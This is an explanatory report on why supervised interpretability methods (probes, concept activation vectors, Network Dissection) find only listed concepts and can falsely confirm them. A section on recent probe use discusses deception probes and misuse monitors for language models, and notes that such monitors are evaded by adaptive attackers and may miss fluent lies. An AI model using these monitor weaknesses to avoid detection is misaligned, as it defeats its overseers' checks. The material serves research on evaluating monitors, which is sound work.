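# Why supervised concept methods find only the concepts researchers look for

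## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity. Much of this work starts from a human concept. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as "contains a wheel" or "is a true statement", collects examples with and without it, and tests whether the network's internal activity differs between the two groups. She learns only about the concepts she chose to test, and even for those she can easily overinterpret a good score.

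Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or hostile to its subject. She takes 10,000 film reviews, half labelled positive and half negative, runs each one through the model, and records the numbers the model computes at one of its middle layers. She trains a small classifier on 8,000 of the reviews to predict from those numbers alone whether a review is positive or negative. On the other 2,000, the classifier is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The layer therefore contains information about sentiment in a form that a simple classifier can use. But she has learned nothing about whether the same layer registers sarcasm, the age of the reviewer, or whether a machine wrote the review, because she had no labels for these. She also doesn't know yet whether the model uses the information about sentiment.

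### Activations, directions and labelled examples

The numbers she recorded are *activations*, the values a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. A layer of a large language model produces thousands of them for every word or piece of a word, so each input becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Her classifier is a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a labelled concept from activations.

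*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, describes the set-up as two functions. The network *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y* and computes intermediate activations *h*. The probe *g* uses *h* to predict some property *z*. The researcher trains *g* on pairs of inputs and labels and leaves *f* unchanged. The probe's score therefore depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each, though people tend to quote it as a fact about the network alone.

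A *linear probe* computes *w · h + b*, a sum of the activations *h* weighted by *w*, plus a constant *b*. It predicts that the concept is present when the result is above zero. The weights define a *direction* in the space of activations. Moving along this direction raises the sum, while moving at right angles to it leaves the sum unchanged. When researchers say that a network represents a concept as a direction, they mean something like *w*. A *concept activation vector* is a direction that separates examples of a concept from other examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a test built on these vectors. It defines each concept by a set of example inputs, which the user can supply long after the network was trained.

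A *supervised concept method* is one that needs labelled examples of each concept it can report, where a person or a rule has assigned each example a value for that concept. The *concept list* is the set of concepts for which the researcher has such examples before the analysis starts. Supervised methods include probes, concept activation vectors and *dissection*, which matches each unit of an image network to the labelled concept whose location in images best overlaps the unit's activity. In *unsupervised discovery*, an algorithm extracts candidate concepts from the activations without labels, and people or a language model then work out what the candidates stand for. A popular tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a model that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large learned set.

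### Coverage

A supervised concept method can return results only for the concepts on its list. If it is given labels for sentiment, tense and topic, it returns results for those three concepts, however much data and computing power it uses. A concept missing from the list gets no score, rather than a low one, so its absence from the results provides no information.

Belinkov considers this an inherent limitation of probing. It restricts researchers to data that has already been annotated, which often means English and a certain range of properties. It also steers them toward properties they expected to matter for the network's task, which can bias their conclusions. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise states that probing can identify only "concepts that we were already looking for".

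Researchers can lengthen the list of concepts they test, but somebody still has to think of each one. Concept activation vectors make adding a concept fairly easy, since it needs only a new set of examples, yet *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* concedes that an interpretation will "unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts". Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, also noted that existing methods use hundreds or even thousands of concepts, and found in studies with human participants that explanations become much less useful beyond about 32. This limit applies to the concepts shown to people, not to the number tested. A researcher could test thousands and display the top twenty, but she would still be choosing among concepts that somebody had listed.

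Interpretability researchers use the term "streetlight interpretability" for work on tasks chosen because they are easy to study. It refers to a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applies the term to its own study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, handles one grammatical task. Told that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. The paper's explanation covers 26 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. The researchers chose the task largely because it was crisp and easy to define. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the same term in a heading and warns that tasks picked for their simplicity give a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary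 one would be; attempts on arbitrary behaviours have gone less well.

Supervised concept methods search only for concepts that researchers have labeled. A researcher using a probe usually finds something, and so may not notice that the search missed other concepts.

### False confirmation

A concept is *decodable* if some probe can predict it from the activations. A listed concept can be decodable even if the network never learned it or does not use it.

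A probe learns from its own training data, and it can pick up regularities of the input that survive the passage through almost any network. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A probe can also learn a different concept that tends to occur with the listed one. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), linear probes whose training data contained no examples of the target concept still averaged 74% accuracy over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. On data like these, a score in the seventies is poor evidence that a probe has found the concept it is named after. Whether 95% on film reviews is better evidence depends on what a cruder probe would score, such as one that had learned only to detect words like "boring" and "masterpiece".

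In this report, a network *uses* a concept if changing its representation of the concept changes its output. Probing alone cannot establish this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and that accidental correlations are easy to find among so many dimensions. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) takes a more demanding standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation insofar as one can reliably decode the expected information from it and intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The researcher with the film reviews has met only the first condition. To test the second, she would have to push the activations along her sentiment direction while the model continues a hostile review, and see whether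 the review becomes favourable.

Coverage and false confirmation need separate treatment because fixing one does little to fix the other, though people often group them under the complaint that probes are unreliable. An intervention that proves the model uses sentiment still leaves sarcasm unexamined. Testing a longer list of concepts makes false confirmation worse. If a test wrongly confirms one absent concept in twenty, a list of 1,000 absent concepts will produce about fifty false discoveries, each with a respectable score.

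The failures overlap when a probe for a listed concept succeeds because of an unlisted one. The result is positive, but the missing concept is mistaken for the listed one. This happened with Othello-GPT, a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Early probes gave positive results for "black" and "white" pieces, but the network was tracking whether each piece was "mine" or "the opponent's".

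### Two senses of "unknown concept"

"Not on the list" covers two different situations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, uses "unknown" for a concept that the researcher cannot specify in advance as the answer to her question, though she may understand it once somebody points it out. For example, a researcher who studies news headlines knows what surprise is, but may not have known that it predicts how many people click. We call this an *overlooked* concept. The paper's case for using sparse autoencoders for discovery is about overlooked concepts.

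The other kind of unknown concept is *nameless*, meaning that humans have no word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) represents the concepts machines have and the concepts humans have as two overlapping sets. Overlooked concepts are in both sets, while nameless concepts are only in the machine set.

The best evidence that nameless concepts exist comes from chess. Early researchers looked in chess engines for correlates of ideas that players already had, such as king safety, and found them. In a 2023 study described by Hewitt and colleagues, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, for concepts that players did not have. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. The grandmasters were able to learn them, which suggests that the concepts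 were general patterns rather than quirks of particular positions. A more famous example comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo startled experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and went on to win. This is weaker evidence because, although a general concept may lie behind the move, nobody has identified it.

The border between the two kinds is open to two objections. The first is that existing language suffices, because a long enough description can capture anything. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be true, but answer that a concept is hard to think with if it takes a paragraph to mention, just as conversation would suffer if nobody could say "house". Their answer makes the border partly a matter of length. The second objection is that the gap will close on its own as models improve and come to share more of our concepts. They reply that systems that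 surpass humans will more likely widen it. AlphaZero is at least one case that supports them, though a chess program is very different from a model trained on human writing.

Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that the overlap is as neat as it looks. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked sentiment reasonably well on a standard collection of labelled sentences. Hewitt and colleagues would call the neuron's concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways that nobody has mapped yet. They assume this difference and do not measure it. The 5% of reviews that the probe got wrong in the opening example may be noise, or they may be cases where the model's concept differs from the researcher's.

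The remedy depends on which kind of concept is missing. If the researcher has overlooked a concept, she needs only a suggestion. Any procedure that produces candidates in ordinary language will help, since she can then label examples of a candidate and test it like any other concept. Peng and colleagues emphasize that once a person knows what the concept is, she can annotate the data directly and no longer needs the activations.

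That method fails at the labelling step when a concept has no name, because annotators cannot mark a property they don't recognise. A language model asked to describe what a group of inputs shares will probably use the closest existing phrase, and it will then look as if someone has found an overlooked concept. People have to learn the concept, perhaps from well-chosen examples as the grandmasters did, before they can test for it. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts and training the model to use them.

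### Probes in audits

These distinctions matter most when someone relies on a probe to judge whether a model is safe or fair. Linear probes take little compute, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a reference list of current interpretability methods, includes them. An auditor who uses them will usually want to conclude either that the model is free of some set of faults or that it bases its decisions on a particular concept.

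An audit that finds no bias has checked only the features it tested. Peng and colleagues observe that existing work on language models in hiring documents how specific demographic features affect decisions, and they suggest looking for a wider range of influences. For example, an auditor with labels for only gender and race might correctly report that neither affects a model's decisions, but miss that the model gives lower scores to everyone with a gap in their employment history.

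A claim about what a model relies on can be falsely confirmed. If an auditor can decode "well qualified" from the model's activations, she may report that the model selects candidates by their qualifications. But the model may be selecting by the name of the university, which is correlated with qualifications.

Some uses don't need such a strict standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that correlated activations can be enough if the correlation also holds on the data where the probe will be used. For example, a developer can use a probe to flag questions about explosives without showing that the network uses the concept of explosives. Detecting deception is harder, because the cases an auditor most wants to catch may look nothing like the ones she could label. Say she trains a probe on false answers to trivia questions, and the probe learns to detect their stiff phrasing.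 When the model later lies fluently about something else, the probe's score stays low, just as it would if the model were telling the truth.

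## How probing, concept activation vectors and dissection work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides research on the inside of networks by its starting point. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into components and then work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a role, such as detecting wheels, and look for the components that fill it. Probing and concept activation vectors are concept-based methods. Dissection starts from the components, as reverse engineering does, but it can describe them only with concepts from a list. The other two methods also use a concept list. The list supplies the labels on the training data in probing, the sets of example images in testing with concept activation vectors, and the possible names for units in dissection.

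### Probing

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to follow information through an image classifier. Belinkov points to slightly earlier work on language by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system.

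Each layer of a network computes its activations from the layer before, so no layer can contain more information about the image than the one below it. Yet the last layer picks out the right class using only weighted sums, which would fail badly on raw pixels. Alain and Bengio conclude that the layers change the form of the information. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of its raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

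A probe measures how far this change of form has gone at a given layer. The input is a set of activations *h* with a label for each. For a choice among several classes the probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* has one row of weights per class and softmax turns the resulting sums into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class, averaged over the examples.

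For a concept that is simply present or absent, this reduces to a single score *s* = *w · h + b* and the loss log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), where *y* is +1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for the others. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if the concept is present and 2.13 if it is absent, so confident errors add the most to the loss. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only better than nearby ones. No training signal passes from the probe back into the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

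Alain and Bengio tested probes on ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier, using the classes the network had already learned to tell apart. The probe's error on held-out images was 99% at the input and 31% after the last block of layers, and it fell at almost every step between. Probes can also test for concepts other than the network's own classes. Alain and Bengio describe inserting probes as a way to ask, "Is there any information about factor \_\_\_\_ present in this part of the model?", and the researcher chooses which concepts to put in the blank.

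The researcher also has to choose where to read the activations, which in a language model means choosing a layer and a position in the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a layer from the middle of the model and averages the probe's score over all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in a prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. If the researcher tries many layers and reports the best, she should choose the layer on one set of held-out examples and measure accuracy on another, or luck will inflate the score. A probe on a large layer can also memorise its training data. The early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million activations per image, so Alain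 and Bengio kept only a random subset of them.

Training a linear probe produces a direction *w* and a held-out accuracy. Belinkov finds that people read a high accuracy as a sign that the information is of good quality, readable or extractable, often without defining these words. Some also take a linear probe's success as a sign that the network uses the property, because they think only a more complex probe would infer features the network doesn't use. They read a low accuracy as a sign that the property is absent or unusable.

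A low score shows only that one kind of probe failed with a given amount of data. The network may still represent the concept. Suppose it activates exactly one of two units when the concept is present, and both or neither when it is absent. The two activations fully determine whether the concept is present, but a linear probe fails because no weighted sum of them separates the two cases.

Few methods are more convenient than probing for a researcher who has the labels. It works on text as well as images and produces scores she can compare across layers.

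### Testing with concept activation vectors

A probe's accuracy has no connection to the network's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* adds this connection with a procedure called TCAV, or "testing with concept activation vectors". The user chooses a trained network, one of its layers, and a class such as "zebra". She then gathers photographs of zebras, images that show the concept (say, striped things), and random images.

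The concept list is therefore a set of picture folders, and each folder can be small. To study what a network associated with dumbbells, researchers collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered most. A later method called ACE makes such folders automatically by cutting images into pieces and grouping the pieces.

A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the striped images from those of the random ones. Its weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Scaling this vector to length one gives the concept activation vector *v*.

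The next step measures how the zebra score responds to movement along *v*. Let *h*(*a*) be the score, before conversion to a probability, that the rest of the network gives to "zebra" when the layer's activations are *a*. The *directional derivative* for a photograph *x* with activations *a*(*x*) is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation, and its dot product with *v*, *S*(*x*), is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move toward "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

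Take a layer with only two units, and suppose the classifier's weights are (3, 4). Their length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra photographs might give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along *v* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1.0, 2.0) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| D | (0.5, −1.0) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
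| E | (3.0, 0.0) | 1.8 + 0.0 = 1.8 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so photograph B counts as much as photograph A, even though B's derivative is a tenth of the size. The paper notes that a different measure could take the size into account.

The choice of layer also affects the TCAV score. If the class scores are weighted sums of the layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every photograph. All the derivatives then have the same sign, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

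Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images and run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. The null hypothesis is a mean of 0.5, at which moving along the vector raises the zebra score as often as it lowers it. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are several tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test.

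The test removes unstable vectors well, but passing it is only weak evidence that an effect is strong. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their mean is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. A mean of 0.78 passes easily. A mean of 0.52 also passes, because it is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, even though the concept raises the zebra score for barely more than half the zebra images.

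It also cannot detect a bias in the concept images, because every run uses the same ones. If most of the striped pictures show shirts, all 500 vectors will point partly toward shirts. The paper suggests checking for this by sorting other images by their similarity to the vector. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits.

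Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar vectors. To draw finer distinctions, the user can replace the random images with examples of related concepts, for instance by training "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed". Many of the paper's results come from these *relative* vectors, which depend on the comparison concepts as well as the target concept.

The researchers checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they partly controlled. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, made some of the captions wrong, and trained four networks on data with different rates of error. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on photographs without them, so accuracy on those photographs gave an approximate measure of how much each network used the captions. TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched this measure. Fifty people who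 instead saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification, identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TCAV's result is encouraging, but the researchers knew both candidate concepts in advance and had added the captions themselves.

In a medical test, the researchers applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a fairly high score for grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. TCAV works well in cases like this, where an expert already has a list of diagnostic signs and wants to know which of them push a prediction up. Its directional derivatives also come closer than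 a probe's accuracy to showing that the network uses a concept, although they measure only the effect of very small changes to the activations.

### Network Dissection

With a probe or TCAV, a researcher picks a concept and looks for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) goes through a network's units one at a time and looks for a concept that fits each. It studies convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so its activations form a map of where in the image it responds.

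To name the units, the researchers assembled a dataset called Broden from five existing collections of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. It has over 60,000 images, according to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019), which used it later. Most labels mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the study, every concept corresponds to an English word and has at least ten samples. The number of images per concept varies widely, from an average of 1,703 per material to only 38 per scene.

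For each unit *k*, the method runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the area above the threshold. This area is the unit's mask, *M*. The method then compares the mask with the labelled area *L* of every concept *c* by *intersection over union*:

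IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|.

The intersection and union are each summed over all images that have at least one label in the concept's category. Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels, wheels cover 20,000, and the two overlap on 3,000. Together they cover 27,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/27,000, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

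The IoU cutoff of 0.04 is low. Two areas of 10,000 pixels each reach it when they share 769 pixels, less than 8% of either. The cutoff is much harder to reach for large concepts. If a unit's mask takes up 0.5% of the pixels counted and a concept takes up an eighth of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.04 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The cutoff is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but a label that barely passes is weak evidence of what an individual unit does.

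Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that the researchers had trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The raters judged only units on which people had already agreed, so the test doesn't cover the rest. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap in the first layer to the Broden dataset, whose colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. If a unit's concept is missing from the dataset, the method gives the unit no label or a wrong one.

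"Network Dissection" found that individual units line up with human concepts more often than arbitrary directions in the same layer do. It applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which made each new "unit" a mixture of the old ones but preserved all the layer's information. If every direction were equally interpretable, the rotation would have made little difference to the number of distinct concepts with a detector, but that number fell by 80%.

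A linear probe would score the same before and after the rotation, because its weights can rotate too. Probes can therefore find a concept that a network spreads over many units, which dissection tends to miss. Dissection also gives each unit one name, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that single units often respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

Dissection is useful for surveying an image network because it requires no training, covers every unit in a layer, and measures different networks on the same scale. Bau and colleagues found more distinct detectors in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on objects, and almost no colour detectors in a network trained only on images without colour. However, adding a concept to Broden is laborious because somebody must outline it in each image, whereas a TCAV user can add one with 30 pictures.

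### Building the list into the network

A *concept bottleneck model* uses the concept list during training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes it as a function *f*(*g*(*x*)), where the network *g* predicts the value of each listed concept from the image *x*, and *f* predicts the answer from those values alone. Researchers can train *g* and *f* separately, train *g* first and then train *f* on its output, or train both together. Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets the weight of the concept error.

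"Concept Bottleneck Models" used ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of birds. A network trained to predict the concepts and the final label together made slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network on the x-rays, but it misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. It got 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on an ordinary network got 9.3% wrong.

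The bird figures need some caution because Koh and colleagues assigned the attributes by species. They labelled all crows as having black wings if most crows in the data did. A network that recognises a crow can then get the wing colour right without using the wings in the image.

These models are attractive mainly because people can correct them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change the bone spur value, and the predicted severity changes with it. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they substantially improved accuracy.

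Unlisted concepts can still get into a concept-based model because the network can encode extra information in its concept values. For example, it might use small differences in the value for "bone spurs" to pass on information about the patient's age. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call this *concept leakage* and consider it the most fundamental drawback of the approach. One explanation they report is that the concept list is too short for the task, and one remedy is to add a few concepts without labels.

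Labelling has become easier since 2020. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how models that match images with text, chiefly OpenAI's CLIP, have removed the need to annotate every image, and Sinha and Zhang note that some researchers use language models to annotate. They still class these methods as supervised. Researchers must name a concept before they can use CLIP to find it.

### Where probes are used in 2025 and 2026

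Most of the recent work with these methods uses probes to monitor language models. Google has deployed probes in public versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse. Kramár and colleagues describe using them to detect prompts that ask for help with cyber-attacks. Screening every prompt with a second language model might double the cost of running the system, but a probe adds little because it reads activations the model already computes. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the cases where the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, reduced errors further, though the error bars were wide.

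Kramár and colleagues' probes had trouble mainly with prompts unlike the training data. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging the token scores works badly here because a longer prompt dilutes the high scores. If 20 suspicious tokens score 5 each and all others score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000. The researchers got better results by using the highest token score instead of the average. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

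In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was at chance for the smallest models, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. They also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. They could decode deception along about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in others, so it is hard to say that any one of these is the model's representation of deception.

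A model's output probabilities offer a simpler way than probes to detect factual errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared the two methods and found that, in every model with more than 410 million parameters, confidence measured from these probabilities detected errors at least as well as the probe. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. Probes therefore have a narrow role, chiefly in settings such as medical advice where a developer wants to stop an answer before the model writes the first word.

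Researchers have also begun to use probes to monitor agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUC of 0.998, which one monitor achieved, does not necessarily show that the monitor identifies malicious content. An AUC of 0.998 means that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one 99.8% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends evaluating a probe by repeating the training with different samples, intervening on the probe's direction, and searching for whatever else the positive examples have in common.

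## What these methods report when the right concept is not on the list

The results seldom reveal that a concept is missing from the list. Dissection gives each unit the best-scoring label available, and a probe or concept activation vector keeps its training label regardless of what it has learned. A researcher whose list lacks the right label will therefore usually get a related one with a fairly high score.

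### The nearest listed concept

Suppose a unit in an image network is active on 1,000 pixels, and 900 pixels carry the label "wheel" in the dataset. The two areas share 300 pixels. Together they cover 1,000 + 900 − 300 = 1,600 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 300/1,600, or 0.19. Network Dissection's cutoff is far lower, at 0.04, so it classifies the unit as a wheel detector, although 70% of the pixels where the unit is active are outside the area labeled "wheel".

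The unit may respond to anything round, including plates and clocks. If the dataset had a label for round objects that covered 1,100 pixels, 900 of them shared with the unit, the IoU would be 900/1,200, or 0.75, and the unit would be labeled "round object." Without that label, it is labeled "wheel." A score of 0.19 wouldn't alert the researcher, since the labels of the ten units that Ramaswamy and colleagues list as examples have scores from 0.04 to 0.28. She could discover the mistake by looking at the other 700 pixels, but a table of unit labels doesn't show them.

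In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) applied an extension of dissection to a network trained to identify bird species. The extension can join several concepts, as in "cat AND white". When they labelled the network's units with ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, the best-aligned concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither has anything to do with identifying birds. Perhaps the "pool table" unit responds to flat areas of green, but a dataset of rooms and streets has no better label for what it detects.

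Another unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. ADE20K has no label for these, so the method labeled the unit "trade name", presumably because shops have signs. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the method used them as labels and the IoU rose, but somebody first had to look at the images and notice what was missing.

### Same network, different labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the dataset. They took two of the collections that make up Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), and used each separately to explain the same scene classifier. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels. These are some of their examples, with the IoU in brackets:

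| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The first row is harmless, but the others would give a researcher quite different ideas of what the network has learned. Unit 384 may simply respond to round shapes, which washing machines and bicycles both have.

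Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether a unit might respond to both pool tables and horses. A unit that detects horses should find them in both datasets, but the concept chosen with one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other.

Concept activation vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each dataset. Both sets of vectors recognised their concepts well, yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. The researchers suspect the datasets' different contents caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images.

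The vector a probe finds may also depend partly on chance. *Probing the Probes* trained probes on 100 images per concept, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in the training data because activations have so many dimensions. Many different directions will separate so few points, and two samples from the same dataset might produce rather different vectors. A researcher therefore shouldn't treat one such vector as the network's own representation of the concept.

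Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data. They admit that this is hard because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder than the answer

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the network recognises the fittings first and infers the room from them. To check whether this order is plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the concepts and compared them with classifiers for the scenes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

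"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five most important concepts in its explanation, which ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". If bathrooms are easier to recognise than bathtubs, the network probably has some other way of recognising bathrooms, such as tiles or the general layout, and the listed concepts merely tend to be present too. The comparison is imperfect because some concepts have very few labelled examples, so they may score low for lack of data rather than because they are hard to recognise.

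A longer list might contain the concepts the network uses, but people struggle with long explanations. In the human study, 125 participants recruited online marked which of the listed concepts were present in each image. With 8 concepts, they recognised 72% of those present and took 17 seconds per image. With 32, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. When they could choose the length of an explanation, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanted 64.

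The limit of 32 is based mainly on these preferences, because nobody attempted the recognition task with 64 concepts. Even short explanations helped little. Participants picking the network's answer from four options were right 65% of the time with 8-concept explanations, and 60% of the time when they saw only example images from each class.

### Concept vectors that follow the background

Probes can also learn to detect things that usually appear alongside a concept. *Probing the Probes* demonstrated this with horses. The researchers trained an ordinary horse probe and ran it on images without horses. They then trained a second probe, using the images that the first probe mistook for horses as the "horse" examples. Probes trained this way were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

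The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room. Much of the ordinary "horse" probe's accuracy therefore probably comes from detecting the places where people photograph horses.

When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the average accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Some of that drop may be due to the odd appearance of the edited images. But when they traced each probe's score back to parts of the image, only 16% of the evidence in favour of a concept came from inside the object's outline. The "car" vector responded partly to roads and vegetation. The "building" vector often relied on an upper corner of the image, possibly because it was detecting sky.

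These vectors do partly capture the intended concept. When the researchers moved activations along the "dog" direction, the network's scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. But a TCAV score for "dog" cannot show how much of the effect comes from dogs and how much from lawns and living rooms.

Better training helps a little. A vector trained to match the object's outline reached 59% on the random backgrounds, but its accuracy on normal images was only 63%. Using the same weights at every position in the image raised these figures to 61% and 73%. No method in the study fully captured its concepts.

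The researchers recommend generating images that strongly activate a vector and mapping which parts of an image it responds to. People already inspect directions from unsupervised methods this way because those directions have no names. They rarely do so with supervised ones because the label already seems to identify what the direction represents.

### Very large and open vocabularies

One remedy for the substitutions that a short list causes is a list so long that something on it always fits. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses the 20,000 most common English words and needs a collection of images but no labels. CLIP scores every image against every word. The method then records how active a unit is on each image and gives the unit the word whose scores best match this pattern.

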